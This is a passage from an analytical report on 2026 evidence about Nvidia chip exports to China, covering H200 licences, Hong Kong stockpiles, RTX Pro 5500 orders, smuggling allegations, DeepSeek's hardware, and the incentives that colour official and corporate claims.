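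- **Delivered.** Only these chips can run in a mainland data centre.

An analyst who had treated the licences as deliveries in August would have been too high by a factor of about 50.

### What came out, and from whom

The table lists the main figures reported in 2026.

| Date | Figure | Who supplied it | Public data that might have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | About ten companies licensed, no deliveries | Sources speaking to Reuters | None for licences; US export statistics for deliveries |
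| 14 July | "Very few" H200s shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong | Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS | US export statistics, Nvidia's accounts |
| 18 August | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent | Two people speaking to the Financial Times | Chinese import statistics, but not the buyers' names |
| 6 November | About 10,000 each for several internet companies | One person speaking to Reuters | Chinese import statistics, but not the buyers' names |
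| 6 November | About 600,000 in Hong Kong | Two people speaking to Reuters | US exports to Hong Kong, Hong Kong's imports |

Kessler is the only person in the table who spoke publicly. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Kessler was defending the licensing policy against lawmakers who thought it too loose, so he had a reason to stress how little had shipped. But Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July support his testimony, since they are consistent with shipments of at most about 40,000 chips.

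AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 licence applications and their status. The official could therefore have been more precise. The department had also just approved three more Chinese buyers of advanced chips, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

The August deliveries were too small to stand out in trade statistics. Twenty thousand H200s at $22,000 each cost $440 million, and China imports far more than that in ordinary computers and parts. The leak to the Financial Times was therefore much more informative than customs data would have been, although outsiders cannot easily check it.

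Deliveries probably stayed small through the autumn. If "several" companies means four to eight, they had received 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by November, or 2–4% of China's estimated two million H100e at the end of 2025. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but they did not give a number.

This pace fits a July report by The Information, cited by AsiaOne, that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The first sizeable deliveries came about eight months after Trump's announcement, so neither the announcement nor the licences were a good guide to when chips would arrive.

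### The chips in Hong Kong

Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could continue to grow. Regulators told the companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong instead, which let them use their American licences without importing into the mainland. Engineers on the mainland could then, in principle, use the chips over a network.

This is impractical for most of the chips because of the electricity they need. Running 600,000 H200s would take nearly 900 MW, almost twice the IT power of the Nusajaya site in Malaysia, and cooling might bring the total to 1,200 MW. Even one company's full allowance of 100,000 chips would need about 145 MW before cooling. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* reported in August that chips sent to Hong Kong would be stuck there without electricity. Companies could still run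 some of the chips in existing data centres, so the stock may not be completely idle.

The size of the stock is harder to confirm. Kessler's "very few" covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. If he and Reuters' sources were both right, nearly all of the 600,000 chips arrived in less than four months, at about 37,000 a week. That is fast but possible, because the chips already existed. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and these may make up most of the Hong Kong stock. The sources may also have counted chips that were meant for Hong Kong but hadn't left yet.

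American export statistics should settle this. Licensed H200s must ship from the United States, so 600,000 of them would add about $13 billion to American exports to Hong Kong between July and November, or about $3.5 billion a month. If exports of computers and parts rose by far less, either the stock is smaller than reported or many of the chips came by another route. The 25% fee would be about $3.3 billion, which could serve as a second check if the Treasury reports the fee separately and collects it when the chips ship.

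Hong Kong's trade data could also help check the report. The city re-exports most of the electronics it imports, so a growing stock of chips there should make its imports of AI hardware exceed its re-exports by about $13 billion. A smaller gap wouldn't disprove the report, because Hong Kong may not count chips as imports if they are only in transit to the mainland. A large gap could also come from smuggling, if chips entered the city openly and left undeclared.

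Nvidia's inventory figure is less useful. The company reports a single worldwide total, and the chips would drop out of it once a distributor or Chinese customer bought them. If Nvidia still owns them, they probably cost about $3.7 billion to make, based on the ratio of cost to revenue in its resale of H20s. Nvidia's supply commitments grew by more than $100 billion in a single quarter, so an inventory rise of that size could easily have another cause. Nvidia is also less likely to write off unsold H200s than it was to write off H20s, because it can sell H200s elsewhere.

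Beijing had still not approved imports at scale by 14 November, according to EconoTimes. Even if it does, it may not let in all 600,000 chips. If the limit of 200,000 reported by The Information still applies, at least 400,000 would stay in Hong Kong or go elsewhere. The influx would then equal at most 7–10% of China's compute, depending on the estimate of the total used, compared with 20–30% for the full stock.

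### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

Chinese companies have ordered far more of the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no American licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million by October 2026, at about $11,400 each, or more than $35 billion in total. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, according to two of the sources in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a republished Reuters story. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, but the buyers mainly want it for inference.

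To compare these orders with the H200s, an analyst needs to know how fast the card does AI arithmetic. *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026) lists the card's memory and its 21,760 processing cores but not that speed. The analyst can estimate the speed in two ways.

PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reports that a consumer graphics card must score below 4,800 on total processing performance to avoid the export controls, compared with about 15,800 for an H100. If the same limit applies to the RTX Pro 5500, the card counts as at most 0.30 H100e.

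A second estimate comes from a similar card, the RTX Pro 5000, which has 14,080 cores. Nvidia (2026) rates it at 2,064 trillion AI operations per second. Such ratings from Nvidia normally count 4-bit operations and assume that the chip can skip half of them, so the equivalent 8-bit speed is about 516 trillion. Scaling this to 21,760 cores gives about 800 trillion, or 0.40 H100e.

A card that fast would score about 6,400 and need a licence, so Nvidia has probably slowed it down. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) supports this by comparing the new card's performance to that of the RTX 6000D, an earlier card that Nvidia slowed to comply with the controls. The best estimate is therefore a little under 0.3 H100e, and the table uses 0.3.

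| Quantity | Cards | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese orders | 6 million | 1.8 million |
| Orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | 3 million | 900,000 |
| One large buyer's projection of deliveries by the end of 2027 | 700,000 | 210,000 |
| 5–10% of all Chinese orders | 300,000–600,000 | 90,000–180,000 |
| Expected deliveries in the first four months | 60,000 | 18,000 |

The orders come to nearly as much compute as China's estimated stock at the end of 2025, but Nvidia can't fill most of them. One source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027, and another said the company had told partners to expect only 5–10% of what they requested. Buyers who expect a shortage also tend to order more than they need, so the 6 million ordered probably overstates demand.

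The projection of 700,000 comes from a Bloomberg report summarised in Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). The same report is the source of a widely repeated figure of 1%, which covers only the first four months, when production is just starting. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* makes the figure sound like the final total.

Some of these orders are on public record. Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, and warned that shortages or foreign restrictions could delay or reduce delivery. This disclosure is evidence that the orders are real, but it covers only 0.3% of the reported total.

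### What the cards are good for

The cards are much less useful for training a large model than their arithmetic speed suggests. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026), they exchange data with one another through PCIe 5.0 x16, the standard expansion slot in a computer. The slot carries about 128 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 900 for the dedicated links between H200s in a server. A cluster of the cards would therefore spend much more of its time waiting for data.

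These cards are better suited to inference. A little over three of them match the arithmetic performance of one H200, and together they have about twice its memory and nearly the same memory bandwidth. However, they draw about 2,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H200.

Cards used for inference can still help with training. A company could serve its users on RTX cards and move its H200s to training. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference. The 210,000 H100e in the buyer's projection could therefore improve Chinese models noticeably, even if nobody links the cards into a large training cluster.

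The price suggests that Chinese companies would rather have H200s. At $11,400 per card, they pay about $38,000 per H100e, compared with $22,000 for an H200. The card orders also make it hard to believe the argument James (2026) made in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that the H200 had come too late because domestic chips had already taken over the market. Beijing's approval seems to limit H200 imports much more than demand does.

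Cards like these may already have added more compute than the licensed H200s. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* reported in October that the GPUs comply with the export controls. A million GPUs would amount to 300,000 H100e at 0.3 H100e each, or 150,000 at the H20's 0.15. Both figures are well above the 40,000 to 80,000 licensed H200s that had probably arrived by November.

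Analysts who count chips from data-centre revenue could miss this flow, because Nvidia has traditionally reported workstation cards separately. The 700,000 cards would cost about $8 billion, which should be noticeable in Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China, $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. But the price is uncertain. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* gives a listed price of $17,999, and an analyst who divided Chinese revenue by that price would miss more than a third of the cards. Nvidia's forecast of no data-centre compute revenue from China could also be correct even if tens of thousands of these cards arrived that quarter.

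## Government intelligence and open-source analysis

Much of what the public knows about the H200 sales came from officials, who can see much more than they publish. Exporters file licence applications and export declarations with them. Investigators can demand a company's sales records, seize a suspect's messages and visit buyers to confirm that they still have the goods, which is called an end-use check. Spy agencies intercept communications and take their own satellite pictures. Outsiders can use only published or leaked information.

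| Question | Officials' evidence | Outsiders' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the chips? | Licence applications, export declarations, sales records | Company accounts, commercial customs data, leaked contracts |
| Did they reach China? | Seized messages, intercepts, end-use checks | Chinese tenders and loan registers, dealers, trade gaps |
| Are they running? | Classified satellite images, intercepts | Commercial satellite images, electricity statistics |
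| Who uses them remotely? | Intercepts, and some licence applications since November 2026 | Leaked contracts, press reports |

Officials are much better placed than outsiders to prove what one company did. According to Grunewald and Fist, the details that lead directly to enforcement are the exporter, the people involved and the serial numbers of the smuggled devices. Outsiders rarely get serial numbers.

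Outside analysts' main advantage is that other people can correct them. Anyone can check and dispute the 20% in ChinaTalk's calculation, but only people with a security clearance can do the same with a classified estimate. Outside analysts can also publish without exposing a secret source or jeopardizing a prosecution. Many of them work in Chinese, while BIS reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024.

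Each side also borrows from the other. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited Epoch AI for the American share of the world's AI computing power. He also stated that DeepSeek was relying on smuggled chips, but he cited a press report published two days earlier, so his letter is not a second source for that claim. Reporters rely on officials too, so an official statement and a newspaper report may agree because one was based on the other.

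### The Megaspeed affair

Officials seem to have started investigating Megaspeed before the press did. The Commerce Department's investigation dates from 2024, while the New York Times published an investigation on 9 October 2025 and Bloomberg followed on 22 December, according to the footnotes of a letter to Nvidia from the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

But the journalists were first to publish numbers that others could use. Epoch AI used Bloomberg's import counts in its smuggling estimate in April 2026, seven months before the government published its own timeline of the case. Megaspeed accounted for about 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known cases.

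The espionage allegation became public on 29 October 2026. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) quotes the New York Times report that American officials had concluded Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, was "a Chinese intelligence asset". Surveillance of her had also revealed a close relationship with Jensen Huang (no relation), who was then running Nvidia and resigned in November.

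Later reporting, still from anonymous sources, added detail about Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a republished New York Times story, reports that she was in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 to autumn 2026. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. The Chinese government denies that she was a spy. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) reports that she now lives in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beyond Nvidia* (2026), investigators have not established that she obtained Nvidia's confidential information.

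The allegation provides little evidence of how many chips reached China. It makes deliberate diversion somewhat more plausible, especially since the ministry reportedly has a working group that helps Chinese companies smuggle chips. But a spy close to Nvidia's chief executive might have been more useful for learning about products and policy than for moving servers. The shipping records in the same intelligence could reveal much more about quantities. Sources told the New York Times that these records show Alice Huang's role in a network of companies that officials have linked to possible smuggling, but the public hasn't seen them.

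The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarises a New York Times report based on corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm. The report found that about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding had flowed through companies linked to Alice Huang's family or business associates. Some of it paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips. The research didn't establish whether the Chinese military had used them.

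The US government doesn't always act promptly on what it knows, so an outsider can't infer from a lack of sanctions that officials have found nothing. The United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, and American companies now need a licence to sell to it (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). Advisers had told President Trump about Alice Huang's links to the spy agency at least twice before the story broke, and he made clear that he did not want to intervene. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

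### Huawei's output

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. Zafar's fuller account, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, describes no evidence or method behind the number.

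TrendForce contrasts the official figure with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If all the extra chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 450,000 H100e, more than two thirds of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

Both figures could be right, because Kessler was talking about production capacity and the Journal about deliveries, which could include chips built from a stockpile of TSMC dies. Outsiders found good evidence of such a stockpile by examining the hardware. The House committee's letter cites the analysis firm TechInsights, which found that the 910C's critical components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. According to the letter, TSMC made nearly three million chips for a Huawei front company. Each 910C contains two dies, so if the three million were dies, they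 would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs.

The official view reported six months after Kessler's testimony was very different. When the White House decided to allow H200 sales, it had reportedly considered estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Three million 910Cs would add about 2.3 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted that China could make the 910C at scale without TSMC, and asked for a briefing on the evidence. Outside analysts can't make much use of either official figure without knowing its assumptions, such as whether it includes foreign dies and how many chips fail testing.

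American intelligence once greatly overestimated Soviet missiles in a similar way. During the "missile gap" of 1957–61, analysts could see very few launch sites, so they relied heavily on how many missiles they thought Soviet industry could build. As late as June 1961, they estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September, with photographs from the new Corona satellites, they cut the estimate to 10–25. The true number was about four. Analysts can just as easily confuse capacity with deployment when they estimate chips. Satellite photographs are less help with chips, because a missile launcher was a large, distinctive object at its own site, while a photograph of a data centre doesn't show which chips are inside. In Huawei's case, analysts learned more by taking a chip apart.

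### DeepSeek's chips

Anonymous officials have made two main claims about which chips DeepSeek used. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had access to "large volumes" of H100s, in a story carried by the Taipei Times (2025). The official gave no number and would not say whether DeepSeek had evaded export controls.

The claim that DeepSeek had "access" to H100s could be true even if DeepSeek owned none. The same official said DeepSeek was trying to use American chips remotely in Southeast Asian data centres, and renting them from another company was generally legal. The claim is also consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it had trained its earlier models on H800s.

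In a second, more specific claim in February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to Arab News, which carried the story.

The Information had reported more than two months earlier that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells. Its unnamed sources described companies installing the chips in data centres abroad, waiting for them to pass inspection, then dismantling them and shipping them to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The February claim may rest on separate intelligence, but The Information's sources might have been officials themselves, in which case both reports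 have the same origin.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from the model. This makes the claim hard to test, because a model without such signs would fit both the official's account and DeepSeek's innocence. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had found Blackwell "fingerprints" in Chinese models. Such evidence is valuable because other researchers can check it. But a developer might also adapt a model to Blackwells because its foreign customers use them, and a fingerprint probably can't show whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia or rented in Malaysia.

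Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Representative Moolenaar cited records of technical help Nvidia had given DeepSeek with its older chips, the H800s. The records support DeepSeek's account of using H800s, but they don't rule out that it also used H100s.

Officials usually reveal the most when they prosecute someone. The Super Micro indictment gave dates, values and methods that outsiders could use in their estimates. Prosecutors have brought no comparable public case over DeepSeek's Blackwell chips.

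### Limits of official knowledge

Officials may also know less than their powers suggest. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had six export-control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in mid-2025, and estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Those chips would fill about 17,500 eight-chip servers, or about 2,900 per officer, and the officers would have to find them among many more legal servers. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

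BIS also does not routinely track where chips are after a sale. Grunewald and Fist argue that American companies often don't know either, partly because they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations and so have little reason to check more than the minimum. They propose that companies notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership. Harithas proposes in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that approved shipping firms report any consignment that fails to arrive on time. Either proposal would give investigators an earlier lead, although a dishonest buyer could still file a false report.

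The government knew even less about chips that Chinese companies used abroad. In *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in June that officials were worried Chinese companies had acquired Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. A buyer that doesn't think it needs a licence won't apply for one, so licence records can't show how common this was. Cloud providers had no general duty to report their Chinese customers, and the November 2026 rule will change this only for customers above its threshold of about 760 H100s. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

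### Checking where chips are

The most ambitious proposal is to use the chips to help verify their own location. In a common design, a server at a known location sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. A chip in Johor could reply to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26.

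A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because its owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested. The method also requires that the key can't be copied from the chip. Otherwise, a smuggler could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in place of a server in Shenzhen.

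This kind of check would have made several of the alleged schemes harder. Replica servers can't sign the random number, and chips that someone dismantled after an inspection would stop responding. A lack of response wouldn't show where the chips had gone, since they might be broken, in storage or disconnected. But if thousands of chips from one buyer stopped responding in the same week, investigators would know which buyer to look into first.

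Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays. Customers could choose whether to install it, so smugglers would leave it out. In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the tracking required by a proposed law, the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing, and that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

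The act would not necessarily require these signals. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), says the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that this is a serious weakness.

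Congress may soon settle the matter through the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put three of them in the defence bill, whose text was due within days. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, since it was among three chip bills being considered for the defence bill in November.

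Under the March version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, so it might not take effect until late 2027. It would apply to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The checks would therefore not cover chips that smugglers had already installed in China, and they would not reveal who was renting a chip in Malaysia. Outside analysts might learn little from the checks unless Nvidia or the government published the results.

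## Reasons to understate or overstate compute

Nvidia and the US government would both have a stake in the results of chip-location checks. Almost everyone else who makes claims about Chinese compute has a stake too, and most could gain from either a low figure or a high one.

| Speaker | Reasons to make Chinese compute look small | Reasons to make it look large |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI developers | Hide banned chips, look efficient, persuade Beijing to allow imports | Attract customers, investors and staff |
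| China's central government | Hide dependence on foreign chips, avoid sanctions | Suggest that export controls have failed |
| Chinese local governments | Avoid sanctions on local data centres | Show that their investments paid off |
| Huawei | Protect its suppliers from sanctions | Win orders from Nvidia's customers |
| Nvidia | Deny that smugglers get its chips | Argue that controls only help Chinese rivals |
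| US officials | Show that controls work | Justify tighter controls, or chip sales to compete with Huawei |
| American AI developers | Reassure their investors | Argue for tighter controls |
| Policy institutes | Defend existing controls, or say that none are needed | Call for new controls, or say that existing ones have failed |

### Claims from China

Chinese developers often complain that they have too few chips. Feith (2026) notes in Senate committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. Such complaints could help persuade Beijing to approve imports, but Tencent's is fairly believable because its capital spending fell at the same time. Alibaba has also advertised its scale by promising to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure. This is consistent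 with its complaint, because a company can own many chips and still have too few to serve its customers.

Developers also have reasons both to publicize their use of Huawei chips and to keep quiet about it. Beijing urges companies to use domestic hardware, and reports in January 2024 presented iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5 as the first language model trained entirely on such hardware. But *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) notes that companies that use Huawei's AI chips risk American sanctions. A developer with business abroad may therefore prefer not to disclose that it uses them.

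China's withdrawal from the Top500 supercomputer ranking made its capacity harder to see. Beijing's refusal to let in most H200s gives the impression that the country can manage without American chips, but Feith suggests that some officials may instead be holding out for Blackwells, and others may already be getting better chips through smuggling, rental or purchases abroad. The refusal is therefore poor evidence of how much compute China has.

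Local governments can overstate their capacity by counting empty racks. At the 76% occupancy reported around Horinger, a total that counts every rack would be about a third too high.

Huawei ordered chips from TSMC through a front company, which hid how many Ascend chips it could build. But it also has reason to make each chip sound fast. The Ascend 910C's specified arithmetic speed is about 76% of the H100's, but Blablová and Rahman report that it reached about 60% of the H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. At 60%, Horinger's figure of 105,000 910Cs would equal 63,000 H100e rather than 80,000.

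### Claims from the United States

American estimates of Huawei's production vary with the policy they support. An official defending the export controls estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Estimates of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026 reportedly helped the White House decide to allow H200 sales.

Feith, who wants tighter controls, cites a much lower estimate for 2026, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Three million 910Cs, or about 2.3 million H100e, would be 6 to 15 times as much. The estimates may count different things, and people tend to quote the one that helps their case, so this gap could arise without anyone making up a number.

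Feith also treats Chinese complaints of scarcity as a sign that the controls work, and smuggling as a sign that they need to be stronger. Both arguments may be right, but together they mean that almost any evidence would support the same policy. His figures can still be sound, and for smuggling he gives Epoch AI's full range as well as its median.

American AI developers may gain if their Chinese competitors can't buy chips. Anthropic clashed publicly with Nvidia over chip exports in May 2025 (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the United States should not sell powerful chips to China. He may well be right, but an analyst should check Anthropic's claims about Chinese compute as carefully as Nvidia's.

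### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and 50,000 chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, at a cost of $5.576 million. A month later, in *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. The two figures are compatible, because DeepSeek's covers only the chips used to train V3.

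| | DeepSeek's report | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | About 50,000 Hopper chips of several types |
| What the figure covers | The cluster for one training run | Chips shared by DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it |
| Uses | Training V3 | Trading, research, training and serving users |
| Cost | $5.6 million, as if renting the chips by the hour | About $1.6 billion to buy the servers |

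The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek's headline cost excludes earlier research. The figure also excludes the price of buying the hardware. At roughly the 2024 price of an H100, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $58 million, ten times the headline figure.

Patel and colleagues explicitly reject some people's claim that the 50,000 Hopper chips were all H100s. They believed that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the total is only 24,500 H100e, which is about 12 times the compute of the V3 cluster, rather than the 24 times that 50,000 H100s would provide.

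The H800s and H20s could also have reached China legally. Only the 10,000 H100s, a fifth of the total, would suggest smuggling, and even those might have been outside China, since Patel and colleagues thought the chips were in several places.

The estimate is hard to check. Patel and colleagues say they are "confident" about DeepSeek's spending but refer readers to a paid product for the details. SemiAnalysis benefits from a reputation for knowing things that others don't, and its customers at the time wanted to know whether DeepSeek's efficiency would reduce demand for chips. But its writers corrected the more sensational claim of 50,000 H100s, which makes them more credible.

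DeepSeek emphasised low costs in its technical report but boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek left compute figures out of its paper on the R1 reasoning model to avoid revealing how many chips it had. That is possible, but many developers with no banned chips to hide leave out the same figures.

Later evidence is mostly about which chips DeepSeek used. Records of Nvidia's technical help support DeepSeek's account of using H800s, while anonymous American officials have linked the company to H100s and Blackwells. The officials' claims make the 10,000 H100s more plausible but don't confirm the total of 50,000, because the officials gave no numbers.

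### Nvidia's statements on diversion

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Acknowledging smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter controls and invited questions about Nvidia's customers.

Huang also argued that China was catching up anyway, saying in mid-2025 that "China is right behind us". Blablová and Rahman tested this claim. Of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China. Huang was closer to right about the quality of individual chips. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only about three times as fast by 2025.

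In April 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". That was roughly true of licensed AI chips, but Nvidia had earned $19.7 billion from customers headquartered in China in the fiscal year that ended in January. Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), claimed that China had actually accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue that year. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted both claims in a letter to Nvidia.

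Culper's figure is far higher than other estimates. Even 20% of the previous year's compute revenue would be about $20 billion, slightly more than the value of all the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025. But Culper also counted sales through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and some of those chips may have stayed there legally.

Huang's argument changed after the Super Micro charges in March 2026. Two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether his earlier remarks had influenced officials who granted Nvidia export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). In June he told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips cannot work without Nvidia's support, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). Repairs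 are probably a problem, but buyers would be very unlikely to pay $900,000 for a smuggled server they couldn't run.

On 1 December, House members questioned Huang under oath in private. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat present, said Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", according to Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Republicans at first said only that Huang had not denied it, as EconoTimes reported in *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (2026). Two days later, Huang told senators in public, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

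The admission was against Nvidia's interest, but Huang's explanation places the responsibility on other companies. He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to server makers. His written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), expresses his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, which could be true no matter how many chips reached China.

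His position on Megaspeed also became more cautious. In the statement he prepared for the House interview, he said Megaspeed had not diverted chips "to the best of my knowledge". In his Senate statement he said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so.

Export law gives Nvidia a reason to choose such words carefully. Whether a company has broken the rules often depends on what it knew, and officials may treat a company that ignores unexplained warning signs as having known. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what the government told Nvidia. Those letters would be a better test of Huang's defence than his current statements. A Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

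Nvidia also has an interest in making its new precautions sound effective. It says its location software, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is equal to less than 2% of the about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped by October 2025, excluding sales to China.

### Discounting an interested source

Suppose an analyst in mid-2025 thought there was a 60% chance that smugglers were moving Nvidia chips into China on a large scale. The table shows how three possible statements would change that estimate. The probabilities are illustrative.

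| Statement | Chance of hearing it if large-scale smuggling exists | Chance of hearing it if not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent auditor finds no evidence | 20% | 98% | 23% |
| Nvidia says there is no evidence | 90% | 98% | 58% |
| Nvidia admits large-scale smuggling | 10% | 2% | 88% |

An analyst who trusted Nvidia as much as the auditor would cut the estimate to 23%. One who allowed for Nvidia's interest would leave it at 58%, because the company would probably have denied smuggling whether or not it had happened. The denial is not evidence of guilt either, so it should not raise the estimate.

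An admission is much more informative because Nvidia had good reason not to make one. Huang's actual admission was less informative than that because it gave no quantities and came after the broker in the Super Micro case had pleaded guilty, when few people still doubted that smuggling took place.

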